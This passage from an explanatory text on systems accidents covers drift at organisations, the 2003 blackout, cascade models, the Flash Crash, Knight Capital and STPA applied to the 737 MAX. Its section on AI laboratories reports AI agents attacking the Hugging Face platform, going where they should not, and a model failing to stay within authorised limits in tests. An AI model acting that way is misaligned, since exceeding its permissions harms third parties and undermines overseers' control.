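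Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe several such gaps. Fighters had to sweep the no-fly zone before other allied aircraft entered, but the helicopters visited a town just inside it so often that they had an official exemption, which nobody had told the fighter pilots about. The radar aircraft's crew normally transferred arriving aircraft to the zone's controller, but left helicopters with the controller for the route in, probably because helicopters rarely went far. That morning the helicopters flew deep into the zone. The zone's controller did not know they were there, and the fighter pilots could not hear them because the helicopters were on another radio frequency.

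Snook's theory predicts that such local habits will work until an unusual day makes the groups depend on each other. It also suggests why commanders may not notice the danger. The commander of the whole operation assumed that every squadron received the helicopters' schedules because the F-16 squadron he flew with did. That squadron had them because its head had gone out of his way to get them.

Drift does not explain everything that went wrong. Leveson and colleagues found that nobody had written procedures for how the radar crew should handle helicopters in the zone, so that practice had nothing to drift from. They also reject Snook's suggestion that a broken computer terminal kept two controllers from coordinating, because controllers did not transfer helicopters even when they sat side by side. The lead fighter pilot fired without waiting for the approval the rules required.

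### How hindsight produces drift

According to one official, investigators identified more than 130 mistakes in the Black Hawk case. With that many mistakes, an analyst can write several convincing histories of the same accident. Rasmussen pointed out that hardly anyone follows work instructions exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule.

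Drift is easy to find after an accident. Every organisation revises its standards, grants exceptions and tolerates some faults, and after a disaster the analyst picks out the decisions and faults that led to it. Suppose that 80% of all organisations relax some safety practice over ten years and that this has no effect on accidents. Drift will still precede 80% of accidents, and an analyst who studies three disasters has a 51% chance of finding it in all three. Showing that drift is dangerous requires comparing organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not.

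Challenger is stronger evidence of drift than most cases because the standard existed before the accident, so NASA's departure from its own design was visible without hindsight. The designers had assumed that no gas would reach the O-rings, and Ray had put his objections in writing before the first flight.

### The argument about AI laboratories

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that companies building advanced AI are prone to drift however capable their systems become. They take four mechanisms from the earlier research and look for each one in the laboratories:

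- Production pressure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay. Laboratories compete with each other, and the United States competes with China.
- Past success gives false assurance when a release without disaster counts as evidence that the next one will be safe.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from decision-makers, because safety teams and product teams work in separate parts of the company.
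- Independent oversight erodes when companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

Their historical cases are Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They acknowledge that they chose these cases for their detailed records, and that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Because all three organisations failed, the argument is open to hindsight bias. They also cite a review that found the same dynamics in all five industries it covered. But the review collected studies that had applied the idea of normalised deviance, so it cannot show how common the dynamics are elsewhere.

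The evidence from inside the laboratories is thin. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted just as it did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite date from 2018 or earlier and so cannot show how any laboratory decides on a release today. They cite public resignations as evidence that safety concerns fail to reach decision-makers. Their argument about oversight is better supported, because anyone can check that the companies publish their own safety policies and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

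The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It grants that AI developers know more about such risks than NASA did, and that everything it describes is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

### Changed pledges and paused training, 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Rasmussen's model closely, because a competitor's position now helps to decide whether the company pauses. It fits Vaughan's less well, because NASA's engineers did not notice how far their standard had moved, whereas Anthropic changed its policy deliberately and in public. A company can also argue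 that pausing alone does little good if its rivals carry on. Whether or not that is right, it is an open argument about strategy rather than an unquestioned habit.

That summer, however, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press linked this pause to different incidents, but both involved OpenAI's agents going where they should not. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI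 had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

NASA never grounded the shuttle over the O-rings before Challenger, so these decisions are evidence against a simple story of drift. The shelved release is the most persuasive, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. The pauses are weaker evidence because they followed incidents too serious to ignore, and NASA also stopped for obvious dangers while it was growing used to ambiguous ones. Anthropic's partial pause came six months after it had dropped its pledge, which suggests that whether or not a company has made a written promise is an unreliable guide to what it will do.

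### Records that would separate drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues propose testing whether companies are learning or drifting by looking at what prompts changes to their safety policies. The changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and moves by competitors if they are drifting. By that standard, the February revision looks like drift and the summer's pauses look like learning. A few decisions are weak evidence, though, and published policies are only one of the records that matter.

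| Record | Sign of drift | Sign of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and reasons for policy changes | Rules loosen after a rival's release | Rules tighten or loosen after new safety findings |
| Limits set before a test | Managers move the limit or grant a waiver when a model exceeds it | Managers hold the model back until engineers have fixed the problem |
| Log of unexpected behaviour | Staff mark repeated cases as acceptable | Staff find the cause, and the behaviour stops |
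| Terms for ending a pause | Work resumes because the schedule requires it | Work resumes when the system passes a test chosen beforehand |

Dates alone will not be enough to show whether policy changes respond to rival releases or to safety incidents. If both occur every fortnight or so, almost any change will come soon after one of each. Researchers would have to decide in advance how soon after an event a change must come to count as a match, and have people classify each change as stricter or looser without knowing its date. Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing the accounts of staff who resigned, but people who leave in protest do not represent all staff, so researchers should also question those who stayed.

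Outsiders can read the published policies, but waivers, logs and restart decisions are mostly internal. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to placing outside evaluators within the company and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Those evaluators could tell drift from learning much sooner than an accident inquiry would, if the companies let them see every waiver, not only the final test results.

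## Cascades in power grids and markets, 2003–2012

An organisation can drift towards an accident for years, but people may have only minutes to stop a failure once it starts to spread through a power grid or a stock market. In the North American blackout of 2003 and the Flash Crash of 2010, automated systems spread the failure while working as designed.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

About 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power on the afternoon of August 14, 2003, some of them for four days. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

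FirstEnergy's operators relied on a computer system that sounded an alarm whenever a line failed or a reading passed its limit. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and no more alarms came. The system still collected accurate data, but operators would have had to search many separate screens to spot a problem, and they had no reason to try. FirstEnergy had no second alarm to warn them that the alarm program had failed, a safeguard Bainbridge had recommended twenty years earlier.

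At 2:41 the server running the alarm program failed too. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, because both servers ran the same stalled program. Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the first server, saw its processes running and thought they had fixed it. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked, and nobody there told them until 3:42 that the alarms were still down.

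Engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault, according to The Register (2004). Two processes could write to the same data at once, but only within a window of milliseconds, and the engineers had to slow the system down to reproduce the fault. The manufacturer, GE Energy (2004), objected to reports that its software had caused the blackout, saying the operators still had access to accurate information.

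GE had a point, because people kept phoning the control room to report signs of trouble. At 2:32 and again at 3:19, the neighbouring utility American Electric Power called about a shared line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarm and saw no problem. A nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes. The operators rarely told each other about these reports. But the software failure also made the calls less convincing, because the operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong, the same mistake Skitka's students had made when their aid was silent.

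The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have provided a second check. Its computer model of the grid normally updated every five minutes, but around midday an analyst switched off the automatic updates to correct an error and forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch. Further data problems kept the model from working properly until 4:04 p.m. The two organisations lost their view of the grid on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons.

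### Trees, lines and relays

Power lines heat up and sag when they carry more current, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space below. The company cleared them on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry. A crew was working three spans away when the second line in the table touched a tree.

| Time | Major line lost | Load as a share of its emergency limit | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
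| 3:05 p.m. | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Tree |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Tree |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% | Tree |
| 4:05 p.m. | Sammis–Star | About 120% | Protective relay |

In this tightly coupled grid, the loss of the three lines to tree contact immediately pushed power onto smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron, and these began to fail as well. One carried 160–180% of its normal limit for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. Two seconds later the Sammis–Star line disconnected, and after that it was too late to prevent the blackout.

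Sammis–Star had touched nothing. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line to prevent damage, divides the voltage V by the current I to get the apparent impedance:

Z = V / I.

In a short circuit, the current surges and the voltage drops, so Z, the ratio of voltage to current, falls sharply and the relay opens the line's circuit breakers. But a heavy load at low voltage also reduces Z. If the voltage falls by 10% and the current rises by 50%, Z drops to 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 60% of its usual value without a short circuit. The relay on Sammis–Star had a "zone 3" setting, which covers faults far beyond the end of the line in case a nearer relay fails to act. This long reach makes the relay more likely to open the breakers during an overload.

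Over the next five minutes, relays with this or an equivalent setting disconnected another 13 important lines. Each disconnection protected one line and moved its load to others. Power then surged around Lake Erie towards the cities that had lost their supply. By 4:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down, though most of New England kept its power. The cascade stopped where dense high-voltage networks could absorb the surges, or where a region had separated with enough generation to meet its own demand.

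The Task Force concluded that these relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service long enough for someone to act, perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, though the investigators could not model the delay precisely. Relays also protect lines and generators from damage that could take months to repair.

The investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed. The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts. If harm is proportional to the power lost and outages last equally long, such a cut is worth making whenever the chance of the larger blackout exceeds 1,500 ÷ 61,800, or about 1 in 41. But FirstEnergy had no system to cut demand automatically, and its operators did not know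 they had an emergency.

Connections between power grids let large outages spread, but they also prevent many small ones. When one of FirstEnergy's power plants failed at 1:31 that afternoon, the company bought replacement power from its neighbours and no customer noticed. These events therefore don't show that connecting grids increased the total harm from outages.

### Branching processes

A branching process describes a cascade with one number, r, the average number of further failures that each failure directly triggers. One initial failure triggers r others on average, these trigger r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the mean total, including the first failure, is

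1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

The mean is a poor guide to the worst cases, so the table also gives the chance of a very large cascade. This calculation assumes that the number of further failures each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent, rare events.

| r | Mean total | Chance of 100 or more failures | Chance of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
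| 0.5 | 2 | Less than one in a billion | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 6.3% | 1.0% |

Between r = 0.9 and r = 0.98 the mean rises fivefold, but the chance of 1,000 failures rises about a thousandfold. For values of r near 1 and large n, the chance of exactly n failures is roughly proportional to

n^(−3/2) × e^(−n/n₀), where n₀ ≈ 2 / (1 − r)².

The first factor falls slowly, so a cascade ten times as large is only about 32 times less likely. The second factor cuts off cascades larger than about 200 failures at r = 0.9 and about 5,000 at r = 0.98. At r = 1 this cutoff disappears and the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large cascades are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the average. There would be no warning of this on most days, and even at r = 0.98, 38% of initial failures trigger no others.

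Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer who studies blackouts, and his colleagues developed a way to estimate r from the outage records that utilities routinely keep. They grouped line outages by timing. A gap of more than an hour starts a new cascade, and within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation of failures. They then divided the number of outages in all later generations by the total number of outages, since any outage could have triggered others. If records show 1,000 initial outages and 250 later ones, r is 250 ÷ 1,250 = 0.2. The method uses ordinary small outages, so an estimate doesn't have to wait for dozens of major blackouts.

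The method infers causation from timing, so if a storm brings down two lines ten minutes apart, it counts the second failure as triggered by the first, which makes r too high. A single average also hides changes during a cascade. In Ohio, the first two major lines failed almost half an hour apart, and an hour later lines were failing within seconds of each other.

Counting only one kind of failure can underestimate r. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the method to line outages, lost demand and isolated parts of the grid together. It uses a matrix in which each entry is the number of failures of one kind triggered by a single failure of the same or another kind. The matrix's largest eigenvalue takes the place of r. In simulated cascades on a standard test grid, including the links between kinds of failure showed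 the system to be closer to the critical value of 1.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues calculated how fragile such an arrangement can be in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010). Their model has two randomly linked networks, with an average of k links per node. Each node in one network needs a particular partner in the other to work.

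The cascade starts when some nodes in the first network fail at random, and their partners in the second network fail with them. Any node in either network that is now cut off from the main connected part of its own network also fails, as does its partner. These failures can cut off more nodes, and the process repeats until no more fail.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and P the share still working at the end. The probability that none of a node's links leads to the core is e^(−kP). A surviving node in a single network needs one connection to the core, so

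P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

In the interdependent pair, both the node and its partner need a connection, so the bracket is squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When P is small, the bracket is roughly kP. In the single network, the right-hand side then shrinks in proportion to P, so the core can shrink gradually, reaching zero at p = 1/k. In the pair, halving a small P cuts the right-hand side to a quarter, so a small core cannot sustain itself and the core is either large or absent. The paper's threshold for the pair is p = 2.4554/k. With four links per node, the two cases compare as follows.

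| | One network | Interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Initial failures needed to destroy the core | 75% of nodes | About 39% |
| Nodes still working just before 39% fail | 54% | 31% |
| What further failures do | The core shrinks gradually | The core vanishes at once |

A single network with a few highly connected nodes, or hubs, resists random failures well because most failures miss the hubs. Hubs give less protection in an interdependent pair of networks, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links per node, a pair is more vulnerable when its links are spread more unevenly.

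The 39% figure depends on strict assumptions, and the 2003 blackout contradicts several of them. FirstEnergy lost its alarms and two servers, but this did not stop the lines from working. New England kept its power after it separated from the main grid, whereas the model would have shut it down. Most importantly, a line can fail from overload while still connected, because electricity divides among all available paths according to their impedance. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) addresses the first of these problems by also covering networks that depend on each other only partly. If the dependence is weak enough, the decline is gradual again.

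Other researchers have studied where failures spread. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015), which Dobson co-wrote, maps which outages make which others more likely. This map differs from the map of the wires, so a utility that reinforced only the neighbours of a weak line could miss the line that fails next. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) cites work by Yang, Nishikawa and Motter that attributes large power cascades to small sets of vulnerable components.

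The interdependent model is still useful as a warning to anyone who tests a power grid and its communication network separately, since both could pass and then fail when connected. It cannot predict how many failures a real grid would survive.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

American share indices were already down over 4% on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the two responsible regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

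At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 large companies. According to Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*, the sale was worth about $4.1 billion and was meant to protect the firm against losses on shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

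Trading volume, normally a guide to how much a market can absorb, was misleading that day. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In principle, such a loop can sustain itself if each contract sold changes hands 11 times within a minute, because those trades alone would make the program sell about one more (0.09 × 11 ≈ 1), equivalent to r = 1. The real figure was probably lower, but the program had no price limit to stop it as the loop grew stronger. In 14 seconds around 2:45, high-frequency traders traded some 27,000 contracts while buying only about 200 more than they sold.

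Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the fall from futures to shares. Many firms had set their systems to pause after an unusually large price move, in case the data were wrong. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers, and a few shares traded at one cent. The relays in 2003 had acted similarly, each protecting one line and overloading the next.

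People still disagree about how much the large order mattered. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, replied that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being filled, and that over half of it sold while prices were recovering. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" because buyers were already scarce, but also that the sale sent the markets into shock. In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but his plea does not establish how much he moved prices that afternoon.

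The same firm had previously sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours without a crash, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The comparison suggests that the size of the order mattered less than a rule that kept selling as the market fell, though the earlier sale also took place on a calmer day, which may explain part of the difference.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

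On 1 August 2012 the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because a technician had not copied new code to one of its eight order-routing servers. These servers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the code was for a trading programme that began that morning, and nobody checked the technician's work.

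That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and they did not retest the function. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. When orders with this signal arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending out new orders.

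The system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. The fault was in the previous version, so reverting to it made the problem worse, even though that is a sensible first response to a bad software update.

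Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, managers saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data, and had responded with changes designed to prevent that particular mistake. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under a rule that required brokers to control such risks. Knight suffered most of the harm, but some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

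### Reaction times and circuit breakers

A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after seeing a signal, but understanding what has gone wrong takes much longer. FirstEnergy's staff took 88 minutes to report that their alarms had failed.

| Event | Time before the failure sped up | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | 60 minutes from the first major FirstEnergy line failure to the loss of Sammis–Star | Most of the cascade took about three minutes |
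| Flash Crash | 13 minutes from the start of the large sale to its most intense trading | 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds |
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes from the first warning e-mail to the opening of the market | About 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes |

In Ohio and at Knight, the people who could have acted had enough time before the fast phase but did not know they needed to act, so faster reactions would not have helped. Knight's 45 minutes were also long enough for someone to disconnect the system, if the firm had decided in advance who could do so and when.

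A market circuit breaker automatically stops or restricts trading when prices move too far or too fast, without waiting for anyone to diagnose the cause. During the Flash Crash, one of these halted trading in E-mini contracts for five seconds at 2:45:28. The pause stopped the selling and gave buyers time to place new orders, and the price of the contracts began to recover when trading resumed. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because the pause did not apply to them. The market-wide breakers for shares did not operate because their lowest threshold was a 10% fall, and the index they followed had lost a little over 9%. In June 2010, the SEC approved simultaneous five-minute pauses on all exchanges for large companies' shares that moved 10% within five minutes.

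Unlike a trading halt, an electrical circuit breaker stops the flow on one line but leaves the demand in place, so the power takes another route. A trading halt is closer to load shedding, which removes some of the demand. But a halt on a single exchange can have the same fault as the relays in Ohio if traders send their orders elsewhere.

Market circuit breakers can also cause the falls they are meant to contain. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. They closed the market twice in the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended them. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the market shut. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the two thresholds were so close together that traders who waited through the first pause risked being unable to sell that day. Knight needed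 a much narrower breaker, which would have stopped only the firm's own orders once they committed more than a set amount of its money, leaving everyone else free to trade.

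## Accidents as failures of control, from 2004 to the 737 MAX

The relays that spread the 2003 blackout worked as designed. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, built a general theory around accidents of this kind. In her view, safety depends on people and machines keeping a system within safe limits, and they can fail to do so even when every part works. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 help to show how much engineers could find in advance by using such a theory.

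### Safety as a control problem

Investigators usually explain an accident as a chain of events, but Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that the choice of events is subjective. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer for a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer used that letter for another beacon, near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft towards mountains. The crew had skipped a check, the printed chart did not match the computer's database, and the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate codes. Leveson lists seven explanations like these, each enough to account for the accident, so an investigator who wants someone to blame can stop at the pilot.

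Her alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It starts from constraints, limits on behaviour that keep a system safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A control structure enforces these constraints. Each controller in it, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback about the process, and a model of how the process works. A thermostat's model may contain one or two variables, while a pilot's must cover the aircraft and what its computers will do next. Accidents become likely when a controller's model stops matching reality, as it did at Three Mile Island, where a light led operators to believe an open valve was shut.

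Leveson illustrates this with a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added the catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at a trickle, so the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. The system lacked a constraint requiring water to flow before the catalyst.

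The same reasoning applies higher in the hierarchy. Legislators control regulators, regulators control companies, and managers control engineers and operators. Rules go down and reports come back, and either can be late or wrong. Leveson agrees with Perrow that interactions cause accidents, but she is more hopeful about preventing accidents, because engineers who remove a hazard do not need to foresee every combination of events that could have led to it.

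STAMP includes all seven explanations of the Cali crash, which is better than choosing one, but it doesn't show an airline with a limited budget which to address first.

### The steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns the model into a procedure for examining a design before anyone gets hurt. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe it roughly as follows, using an aircraft's automatic brakes as an example:

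1. Analysts list the losses that the people affected want to prevent, such as deaths or a damaged aircraft.
2. They identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. An aircraft leaving the runway is a hazard. A brake failure is only a possible cause of one. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint: the aircraft must stay on the runway.
3. They draw the control structure, with the commands and feedback that pass between controllers.
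4. They take each command and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. The brakes may not engage on landing, may engage during take-off, may engage too late, or may release too soon.
5. They write causal scenarios to explain how each unsafe command could arise, and how a safe command could go out without having its intended effect.

Analysts assume the worst case throughout, so they keep an unsafe command in the analysis even if a backup exists or a pilot would probably correct it.

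### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines. Its tests showed that they pushed the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

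The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser whenever the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Boeing originally designed the system for higher speeds. When it extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, it raised the largest single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

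On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the displays on the two sides showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds, and the crew raised it again. MCAS paused while they briefly extended the flaps, then lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

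On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots to cut off power to the stabiliser's motor in such a case, and this crew did. But the nose was still too low. With the motor off, the pilots could not raise it electrically and had to keep pulling on the control columns. The flight data suggest they later restored the power. They made two brief corrections about half a minute before impact, and five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose for the last time. All 157 people on board died.

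The MAX fleet had made fewer than a million flights and had two crashes when regulators grounded it. That crash rate is more than ten times the 2024 rate for all airliners, though a rate based on two events is very rough. MCAS therefore seems to have both increased risk and moved it from the aircraft's handling to a sensor and the pilots' reactions.

### The method applied to MCAS

An STPA of MCAS would start by listing deaths and the loss of the aircraft as the outcomes to prevent. The main hazard is that the aircraft gets too close to the ground, so no controller should be allowed to hold the nose down when the aircraft needs to climb. MCAS and the pilots both control the stabiliser. Boeing supplies the software and the manuals, and the FAA has to approve the design.

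| Unsafe control action | By MCAS | By the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Leaves the nose high near a real stall | Leave the motor on when MCAS misfires |
| Given when dangerous | Lowers the nose in a normal climb | Restore power while the sensor is still wrong |
| Wrong time or order | Lowers the nose again five seconds after a correction | Cut the power before raising the nose |
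| Wrong duration | Turns the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up | Stop correcting too soon |

The causal scenario for MCAS itself is simple. It relied on a faulty reading from one angle-of-attack sensor and did not compare that reading with the other sensor's.

The pilots' understanding of the situation was wrong for other reasons. Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most of the fleet because a software error had tied it to an optional display. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser covered uncommanded movement that "occurs continuously", but the movement MCAS caused stopped whenever the pilots corrected it and then resumed.

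Boeing's engineers also misjudged the pilots. They assumed that a crew would recognise the problem easily and respond at once. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the assumed response time was four seconds. When Boeing tested this in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser but left out the shaking column and the other warnings that a bad sensor would set off. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, found that Boeing had also assumed, without recording it, that a misfiring MCAS would move the stabiliser continuously. Boeing did record its related assumption that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway.

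Finally, the FAA depended on the company it was supposed to control. The NTSB explains that manufacturers and their suppliers carry out safety assessments, which the FAA reviews and accepts. The FAA also authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The agency could hardly employ enough specialists to do all this work itself, but delegation means that much of its feedback comes from people with a stake in the result. Boeing's KC-46 military tanker had a similar system to the 737 MAX's, though the tanker's version compared two sensors. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing pointed regulators to the tanker's system as sufficient evidence that the MAX's was safe.

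### Foresight and hindsight

Such a table is easy to fill in after two crashes, so the useful test is how much of it someone could have written by the summer of 2018, before either one.

| Finding | Evidence before the first crash |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor can trigger MCAS | Visible in the design; a Boeing engineer asked about it in an e-mail in December 2015 |
| Repeated movements can add up | Visible in the design; two uncorrected movements make 5 degrees |
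| Pilots may react too slowly | A Boeing test pilot took over ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic |
| Other alarms may hide the problem | None from Boeing's tests, though a simulator could have provided it |
| A crew may cut the power too early and then restore it | An analyst could have listed both actions, but would have had little reason to expect this sequence |

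Analysts could have reached the first three findings without hindsight, but Boeing had already identified the hazard. Its safety assessment considered the possibility that MCAS would move the stabiliser by the maximum amount without cause. Boeing mistakenly rated this "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity, because it relied on the pilots to respond promptly. STPA would have been most useful here, because analysts using it cannot dismiss a scenario by assuming that the pilots will cope. After the crashes, Boeing made straightforward changes to MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column.

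STPA might not have saved the aircraft, for two reasons. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) notes that Boeing's engineers and test pilots knew of the problem well before the crashes. Its managers might therefore have ignored an STPA report too. A worst-case analysis of a whole airliner also produces a very long list, and in 2018 nobody could have known which entry would matter. In his MIT thesis, the longer version of the same work, Lopes Rose found that STPA could expose assumptions like these in the MAX's systems, but he already knew how the aircraft had crashed, and Leveson was his adviser.

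### Comparisons with older methods

Engineers mostly use two older methods. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted outcome and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they work out what would happen if each component failed. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson argues that the standard tools, most of them 50 to 70 years old, rest on assumptions that no longer cover all the causes of accidents.

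Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, in much less time. They are judging their own method, and other comparisons are less one-sided. An MIT thesis, *A systems-based analysis method for safety design in rocket testing controllers* (2019), found that STPA took 83% as long as a comparable FMEA and gave the same or similar results. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system in 2019 and also got similar results. In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students analyse three systems with STPA, fault trees and FMEA. The students found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time to use it.

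So STPA probably finds more scenarios where software and people interact, which is what it was made for, but the claim that it always finds far more for less work is too strong. These studies also only count scenarios on paper, and none shows that companies using STPA have fewer accidents, which would be hard to measure in industries where accidents are rare. The FAA was interested enough in the method to publish *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024).

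### Missing probabilities and dependence on the analyst

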